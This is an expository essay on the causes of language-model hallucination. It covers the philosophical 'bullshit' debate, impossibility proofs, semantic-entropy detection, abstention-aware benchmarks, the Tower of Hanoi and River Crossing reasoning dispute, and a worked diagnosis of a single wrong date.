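Some philosophers think a model does the same thing when it gets an answer wrong as when it gets one right. If it names the Indian Ocean under one prompt and the Pacific under another, they think it is misleading to ask what went wrong the second time, because the same process produced both answers and only the first happened to be true.

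A single answer can contain both correct information and errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, it correctly named his university, Carnegie Mellon, but invented the title and gave the wrong year. The model used the same procedure to produce the true and false parts of the sentence. On this view, sorting a model's errors into kinds reveals little about their cause, because they all come from the process that also produces correct answers.

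### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

The best-known version of this view is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They take the word from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which describes people who speak without caring whether what they say is true. A student who bluffs through a seminar without having done the reading is bullshitting in this sense, but a liar isn't, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

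Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and they distinguish two forms. In hard bullshit, the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to. The bluffing student produces it because he wants the class to think he is trying to answer the question. Soft bullshit involves no such intention, as when someone talks just for the sake of talking.

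"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce text that resembles human writing. Either way, it is indifferent to truth. The model may still be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely continuations of a text, but a good human bullshitter also mixes in plenty of truth to be convincing.

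Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a person in conversation, and its developers refined it for that function in a process similar to artificial selection. Some philosophers think a function acquired this way is enough for something like an intention. If they are right, ChatGPT intends to pass for someone with beliefs and an agenda, as the definition of hard bullshit requires. Hicks and colleagues concede that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

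In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation", partly because each word suggests that something unusual happens when the output is false. They count true outputs as bullshit too, because the same process produces them. They also doubt that connecting the model to a database would solve the problem, because the model would only use it to make its text more convincing. Their evidence includes a 2023 test in which GPT-4 improved only moderately at maths when connected to Wolfram Alpha, a calculation program. Their doubt about databases is a claim about engineering more than philosophy, and a test of one early system is weak support for it.

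### Replies from other philosophers

Fisher (2024) thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right but doubts that Frankfurt's definition applies to a machine without a mind, because indifference may itself be a mental state. Hicks and colleagues avoid this problem by treating indifference as the mere absence of concern. But bullshitting also requires a speaker, and speaking normally requires intentions, which is why stones that happen to form the word "hi" on a beach aren't greeting anyone.

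Fisher therefore defines *mindless bullshitting* without reference to mental states. A system does this when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Ordinary text generation meets this definition, but checking a draft against other sources or retrieving the answer from one does not.

In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT placed it in the summer of 1992 and added laughing onlookers and photographers. A month later, it answered the same prompt that there was no record of the event. OpenAI seemed to have added a check, though Fisher notes that other users could still get invented accounts.

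Her definition makes a distinction that Hicks and colleagues don't make. Under it, a system that guesses is bullshitting even when the guess is correct, but a system that looks up an answer in a bad encyclopedia and repeats its mistake is not. The familiarity features that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are hard to classify under this definition, because they affect whether the model answers but respond to the name in the question, not to the truth of the answer.

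Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) would judge the output instead of the process. Wyatt summarises their reasons and develops the idea in *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk. One reason is that models tuned for accuracy do seem to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Another is that a good account should be selective, which Wyatt illustrates with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Hicks and colleagues have to call both outputs bullshit. Wyatt defines bullshit as an assertion that is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but furthers none of the inquiry's aims, so he applies the word only to the first output.

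This is a sensible way to decide which answers to discard, because a wrong birthday and a wrong letter count are equally useless to the person who asked. It doesn't help to explain those answers, though. Wyatt treats the cause of a bad output, such as a gap in the training data or a flaw in the prompt, as a separate question.

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) objects to the premise that the model is indifferent to truth. He argues that a compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet helps a walker find geographic north, just as the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. He adds that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack, and that someone rehearsing a play is also indifferent to the truth of the lines, but nobody would call that bullshit. In a longer academic article, *Has the world gone botshit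 crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that earlier replies fail to address the argument on its own terms or do so only partially. Among these replies he includes those by Fisher, Gunkel and Coghlan, and Tigard (2025). Tigard's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* is a short guide to when to call bullshit on a chatbot.

Hicks and colleagues accepted that ChatGPT can track truth indirectly, but they called this incidental. That claim is harder to defend if developers choose between models partly by how many questions the models answer correctly.

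### A proof that every model gets something wrong

Two lines of mathematical work reach related conclusions without making claims about minds. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use diagonalisation to argue that no computable language model can answer every possible question correctly.

We can list all possible questions, and also list a set of models, each a program that always produces an answer. We can then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. The table shows the start of such a list for yes-or-no questions.

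| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | **No** |
| Correct answer, by definition | No | No | Yes |

Each model is wrong about at least one question, the one with its own number. If questions can have more than two possible answers, we can define the correct answer to question 3 to differ from the answers of models 1, 2 and 3, and so on for later questions. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

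The proof assumes that every question has exactly one correct output and that any other output, including "I don't know", is a hallucination. The term is therefore much broader here than usual.

The proof also chooses the truth *after* the models, specifically to defeat them. If a program can generate the list of models and run each of them, another program can work out the correct answers. That second program is itself a model that never errs on these questions, and it escapes the proof only because it isn't on the list. So the theorem shows that every model fails for some possible set of truths, but not that one computable set of truths defeats every model. (Some questions do defeat every program, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, but few people ask a chatbot about those.)

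The theorem also doesn't give an error rate. A model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and still correctly answer every question people will ever ask it. The proof applies to any program that answers questions, so it doesn't depend on how language models work.

### Valid outputs and the full range of outputs

The other line of work is closer to how a model learns. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a learner that sees valid strings from an unknown language, one at a time, and has to produce new ones. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages but doesn't know which is true. They prove that some learning method will always reach a point after which every string it produces is new and valid. However, the strings may cover only a small part of the language.

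An invented language shows why. Each word is *ma* or *ki* repeated one or more times, such as *ma*, *mama* or *kikiki*. A word can have any number of *ma*s, but there may be a limit on the number of *ki*s. The learner doesn't know whether there is a limit or what it is, and the longest *ki* word it has seen so far has five *ki*s.

The learner can avoid all errors by producing only *ma* words, since there are always new ones, but then it leaves out any new *ki* words. Kalai and colleagues call this failure "mode collapse". If the learner instead produces a word with six *ki*s, it goes beyond its examples. The word is invalid if the limit is five and valid if the limit is higher or doesn't exist. The learner makes the same guess from the same evidence in each case, which is the point Hicks and colleagues make about ChatGPT.

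More examples may not solve the problem. The learner might see thousands more words, none with six *ki*s, conclude that five is the limit, and then see a word with six. After many more words it might settle on six, then see a word with seven. If there is no limit, this can go on forever, and the learner's range is too narrow each time it settles. But if it never settles on some number, say nine, that may be the true limit, and the learner will then keep producing invalid words or leaving out valid ones. No method of learning from valid examples alone is certain to arrive at exactly the right set of words.

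The difficulty arises only because there may be no limit. If the learner knew there was one, it could stop at the longest *ki* word it had seen, and it would eventually learn the whole language.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this conflict between validity and range is common. For most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, can't achieve both. A similar conflict applies to the image generators that Kamb and Ganguli study, because a diffusion model that met its training target perfectly could only copy its training pictures.

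However, Kalavasis and colleagues also find that the learner can avoid this problem if it is given examples of invalid strings. In the invented language, the learner can assume there is no limit until it sees a *ki* word marked as invalid, then set the limit just below the shortest such word. If it eventually sees every invalid word marked, it ends up with the right language whether or not there is a limit. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that post-training can supply these invalid examples, because feedback on a model's answers identifies the wrong ones.

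### A program that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues object to calling hallucinations "inevitable" because a program with a database and a calculator could avoid them entirely. It would look up the chemical symbol for gold in the database, work out 3 + 8 with the calculator, and answer "I don't know" to any question it couldn't answer with either.

This is consistent with the theorem of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, because they would count most of the program's abstentions as errors. It is also consistent with the result about range, because the program avoids invalid answers by leaving out most of the valid ones, as the learner that produces only *ma* words does. But it shows that neither theorem makes plausible falsehoods unavoidable for every system. They are unavoidable only for a system that has to answer every question or cover the full range of valid text, and even then only under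 the other assumptions of the proofs.

Kalai and colleagues offer the program as a counterexample, so it doesn't matter that nobody would want to use it. It is only as accurate as its database, and it will be tedious to use if it accepts only questions in a fixed wording. If the developer adds a language model to match new wordings to the stored questions, the system can make mistakes again, because the model may pick the wrong entry. The program also bears on the argument about bullshit, because it cares no more about truth than ChatGPT does, but its answers are reliable.

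### Does one process mean one cause?

Hicks and colleagues are right that a language model has no separate procedure for falsehoods, but it doesn't follow that all its falsehoods have the same cause. Routledge's compass shows why. The needle produces every reading in the same way, by lining up with the magnetic field around it. One reading may be a few degrees off because magnetic north isn't geographic north, and the walker can correct it with a figure printed on the map. Another may be wrong because there is a steel knife in the walker's pocket, and the walker has to move the knife to correct it because the figure on the map doesn't account for it.

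Kalai and colleagues' theory has the same structure. A single inequality covers both the miscounted Ds and the wrong birthday, so in a sense they also hold a one-process view. But it still matters whether the judge's error rate is high because the model is poor or because there is no pattern to learn. They also reject the idea that predicting one word at a time causes these errors, because people produce words one at a time too. Their bound applies to any model fitted to a body of text, though they allow that a particular design can add further errors.

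The description "predicts the next token" is also very coarse, because it applies equally to a model that adds two numbers using many partial rules and to one that repeats a sentence from Wikipedia. When researchers disabled some of those rules in Llama3-8B, its accuracy fell mainly on the sums to which the rules applied. This selective damage would be hard to explain if the process had no distinct parts.

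Errors from one process can also differ in how much they vary when a question is repeated. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave dates in July, June and January. Its ten counts of the Ds in DEEPSEEK were all 2 or 3. This is weak evidence, since three answers are few and there are far more possible dates than plausible letter counts. The two errors differ more clearly in how they can be fixed, since reasoning can correct the count but can't supply the birthday.

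## Evidence that tells the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results on five simple tests. One test is to repeat a question, as Kalai and colleagues did with the birthday and the letter count. The table describes tendencies, and a single error may be an exception to any of them.

| Test | Guess at a missing fact | Badly learned pattern | Stored fact not used | Copied falsehood |
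|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in the same words | Different wrong answers | The same wrong answer, or a few close together | Often a mixture of right and wrong answers | The same falsehood each time |
| Reword the question | Still wrong | Usually still wrong | Often right | Usually still wrong |
| Compare rare cases with common ones | More errors on rare facts | More errors on unusual cases of the rule | More errors on rare facts | More errors where many people repeat the falsehood |
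| Let the model reason first | No improvement | Often an improvement | Sometimes an improvement | Little improvement |
| Let the model look the answer up | Improvement, if the source has the fact | Little improvement | Improvement | Improvement, unless the source repeats the falsehood |

The table has no column for the view that true and false answers come from the same process, because that view doesn't predict how one error will differ from another.

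A high error rate on rare facts does little to distinguish guessing from failed recall. Miao and Kearns linked rare facts to guessing, and Calderon and colleagues linked them to failures of recall.

### Asking the same question ten times

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues compared repeated answers by meaning. Comparing them word for word would exaggerate the differences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Several later studies build on this method.

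They had a model answer each question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A second language model then checked whether each answer implied the other, given the question. If two answers imply each other, they go into the same group. The *semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(C) · log₂ p(C)

Here p(C) is the share of answers that fall in group C. The paper also has a more complex version that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which requires access to those probabilities.

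Suppose a model has to give the birth year of an obscure composer. In ten samples it answers 1871 three times, 1868 twice, 1874 twice, and 1859, 1880 and 1882 once each. The semantic entropy is

0.3 × 1.74 + 2 × (0.2 × 2.32) + 3 × (0.1 × 3.32) = 2.45

The highest possible score for ten answers is 3.32, when all ten differ. A score of 2.45 is a clear sign that the model is guessing.

Now suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and all ten answers say yes in slightly different words. They form one group with p(C) = 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0. Ten answers that correctly name Portugal as the home of fado music would also score 0. The method therefore can't flag the myth without also flagging every correct answer that the model gives all ten times.

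Farquhar and colleagues measured how well entropy detects wrong answers using AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly picked right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79, while entropy based on exact wording scored 0.69. These tests counted every wrong answer, including kinds that the method isn't meant to catch, so 0.79 probably understates how well it detects the errors it targets.

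The grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method put the two dates in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are arbitrary and change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense. Farquhar's definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation and misconceptions learned from the training text. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these kinds of error have different causes and that grouping them all under "hallucination" is unhelpful.

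*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* attributes confabulations to a lack of knowledge, but varying answers don't establish that. In one of its examples, a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. This could equally be an access error, in which the model has the knowledge but sometimes fails to retrieve it. The 2026 paper *Self-Attention as Transport* similarly notes that high semantic entropy, meaning wide variation in the meaning of sampled answers, indicates uncertainty but not its cause.

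### Wrong answers that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them consistently. They compared a model's most probable answer with 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 at detecting errors that varied and only 0.36–0.54 at detecting self-consistent ones.

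This result follows almost directly from the definition, since unanimous answers have an entropy near zero. The score can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than the errors. A classifier trained on the network's internal activity also did worse, which is more informative. Its scores fell from 0.86–0.96 on varying errors to 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones, even when the training and test questions came from the same collection. Self-consistent errors therefore seem to be harder to distinguish from right answers in the network's internal activity as well.

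Compared with smaller models, larger models made far fewer varying errors but roughly as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues, repeating a question will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

As in Simhi's study, different models mostly made different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is some evidence against copied myths as the main cause of the unanimous errors, but it is limited because the Llama model is five times as large and may have answered more of the questions correctly. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open.

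Whether an error counts as unanimous also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. Farquhar used a temperature of 1 and Tan used 0.5. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples are all wrong is 0.8^15, or about 4%. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so 0.8 becomes 0.94 and the chance that all 15 are wrong rises to about 40%.

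Training can also change how much a model's answers vary. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that a small Llama model gave ten identical answers in about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. They then fine-tuned several models on varied wordings of correct answers. The models' wording became more varied in general, but the meaning of their answers varied more mainly when they were wrong. The best version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on one test, up from 0.73, though ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 0.80. The results suggest that some errors a model repeats in every answer don't come from a single, firmly stored falsehood, since further training can make the answers differ.

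The usefulness of semantic entropy also varies with the benchmark. In *BEACON* (2026), it scored only 0.60 by itself, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals, including whether an answer survives rewording, reached 0.82 in its best run. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation, but *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate the entropy with 41% fewer samples on average.

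### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

A benchmark that doesn't count abstentions as wrong answers can show how readily a model guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of this kind in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

The results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version launched in October 2026, include three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions, so it amounts to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate is

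wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that gets 95 out of 100 questions right and five wrong has a rate of 100%. A model that gets none right, abstains on 99 and gives one wrong answer has a rate of 1%. In August 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed for the previous version was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

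We can use the net score and the two other measures to calculate how often some models are wrong over all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting had the best accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is A, then A − 0.11 × (100 − A) = 54, which gives an accuracy of about 59%. The values in the table are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

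| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or abstention | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable gave more right answers, but Carbon was wrong far less often because it left more questions unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, 4%. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

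Abstaining and knowing the answer were already separate abilities when the benchmark launched. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the time that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates while Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and that the leading models' net scores were barely above zero. A net score of 54 is a large improvement, especially since version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

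These differences fit the claim that developers can change how often a model guesses without changing what it knows, but they don't show why a given answer was wrong. Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have refused or admitted that it didn't know. But some of those wrong answers may be access errors.

### A failure to generalise, or a flawed test?

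A wrong answer is evidence about a model only if the test was fair. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. They reported what looked like a dramatic failure to generalise, and the dispute that followed was largely about whether the test was fair.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, but the same short procedure works for any n. A model that has learned the procedure from small stacks should be able to apply it to large ones.

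Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Claude with reasoning nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at eight, which takes 255. Near the puzzle size where their accuracy reached zero, the reasoning models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

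*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) summarises two objections from a reply by Lawsen and colleagues: some of the puzzles had no solution, and the limit on output length may explain why the models began failing once the puzzles reached a certain size.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right for River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that a boat for k people can take N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for the larger groups, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and a model's failure on those puzzles is no evidence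 of whether it can generalise.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it had trouble with four pairs, and especially five, in a boat for three. These harder cases have very few solutions, while a larger boat allows many. The impossible puzzles don't explain all of the original failures, because Claude had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, this is a pattern the model had learned badly.

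Output limits are a poorer explanation. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution for eight disks takes 2,550, and only puzzles with 13 or more disks need more than the limit. Reasoning uses tokens too, so the real limit comes at fewer disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning* reran the Tower of Hanoi with a budget of 30,000 tokens. The models never ran out, so the paper concluded that the budget wasn't the main problem.

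Dellibarda Varela and colleagues instead asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with only four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule.

But a model can fail on long puzzles without failing to generalise. Suppose it applies the right procedure and gets each move right 99.5% of the time. It will complete the 31 moves for five disks without an error in 86% of attempts (0.995^31), the 255 moves for eight disks in 28%, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks in under 1%. Its accuracy on whole puzzles would fall sharply even though it follows the same rule equally well at every length.

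*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) argues for an explanation of this kind, in which small random errors accumulate. The researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted their model. Asking for a few moves at a time wouldn't prevent this, because one bad move still ruins the attempt.

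A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. If the chance of an error per move were the same in both puzzles, the first mistake should come at about the same point. The error rate may rise with the size of the puzzle, or the model may start on a different strategy when there are more disks.

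A useful test would separate choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) uses a format designed for this, in which the prompt supplies the strategy and the model writes out both the move and the resulting position. If most errors are in the positions, the model is applying the right rule to the wrong state. The models in the original dispute date from early 2025, so newer ones may not fail at eight disks.

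### What reasoning and looking things up repair

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same point as without it. *A model of errors in transformers* reports a similar result for a task in which a model looks for the largest sum it can make from a list of numbers without picking two neighbours. The prompt included detailed instructions, but accuracy still fell as the list got longer. If a model carries out a procedure badly, a description of the procedure may not help.

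Errors caused by missing facts are easier to correct. Farquhar and colleagues removed the reference passages from their question sets because models made too few mistakes to study when the passages were in the prompt. This suggests that a model usually answers correctly when the prompt includes the right passage.

Finding that passage is harder, which may explain why outside knowledge corrected so few of the persistent errors in the tests by Kim and colleagues. The methods that supplied this knowledge flagged all three kinds of error at similar rates, so they added text even where rewording might have been enough.

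Reasoning shows almost the opposite pattern. It helps with letter counts, but it helps with facts only if the model has stored them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) offers a reason why it helps with longer problems. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from a mistake two to three times as often as ordinary models. On two other benchmarks, both kinds of model recovered about equally often, but reasoning models made logical mistakes in 32–45% of cases, compared with 53–55% for ordinary models.

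Reasoning can also make answers worse. In the same study, ordinary models did better than reasoning models on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the paper describes as a pattern-matching task, and they recovered from more of their mistakes there. Shojaee and colleagues saw a possible reason in Claude's reasoning on easy puzzles, where it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones.

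The evidence that reasoning adds *factual* errors is weaker. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on "snowballing", in which a model builds on a false statement it has already written instead of correcting it. For example, an invented date early in a long chain of reasoning could lead to an invented cause later. Reasoning could plausibly multiply false statements this way, but we can't tell from this how often it does, or whether the final answer would have been right without the reasoning.

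These findings come from different models and tasks, so they are only a rough guide to which remedy suits which error. A better experiment would give one model the same questions four times: unaided, with reasoning, with a passage known to contain the answer, and with both. The questions would need to cover letter counts, common facts and rare facts.

### Diagnosing one wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot without web access when a bridge in a small town opened. It answers 1931, but the town's records give 1913. The bridge and the test results below are invented, but anyone could run the tests.

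The first step is to check that the answer is wrong. If the bridge opened to trains in 1913 and to cars in 1931, the question was ambiguous, and the test is as unfair as a river puzzle with no solution. Suppose the records show only one opening, which rules out that ambiguity. The user also supplied no documents, so this isn't a source-conflict error.

The user then asks the same question ten more times, each in a new conversation. The chatbot answers 1931 seven times, 1929 twice and 1913 once. The semantic entropy is 1.16, which is well above zero but far from complete scatter. The one right answer is weak evidence that the model has stored the date, because a model picking at random from 50 plausible years would include the right one in ten guesses about 18% of the time.

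Next, the user rewords the question in ten ways, without adding hints, and gets 1913 four times. Random guessing among 50 years would do this well only about once in 33,000 tries. But a model's guesses aren't evenly spread, and it may favour 1913 for any old bridge. To check, the user asks the same ten questions about several made-up bridges in the same region. If 1913 hardly ever comes up, the model has very probably stored something about the real bridge, and the original answer was an access error.

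Letting the model reason adds little evidence at this stage. Suppose it writes that the bridge opened the year before the First World War and answers 1913. The model was already right in four of ten rewordings, so one more right answer isn't surprising, even if it looks like successful recall. To tell whether reasoning helped, the user would have to compare many attempts with reasoning and many without. Giving the model the town's records is the best remedy and will probably produce 1913 too, but it is a poor diagnostic test because it would work almost as well if the model had never seen the date.

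It is still unclear why the model usually answers 1931. A local website may have swapped the digits, in which case the training text contained both dates and the model partly copied the error. Or the model may have stored the right digits but represented their order badly. Finding the mistake on a website today wouldn't show that the page was in the training text.

The case would be harder if every sample and every rewording had given 1931. The model might have copied that date from its training text, settled on a fixed guess, or stored the right date in a form that none of the questions retrieved. Semantic entropy would be zero, so it would not flag the error. The user could add that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. If the model then abstains, 1931 was more likely a guess. If it still answers 1931, someone would have to search the training text, which usually only the developer can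 do. Even a search might not settle the cause, because if the text gives 1913 once and never mentions 1931, the model could have failed either to store the date or to retrieve it.
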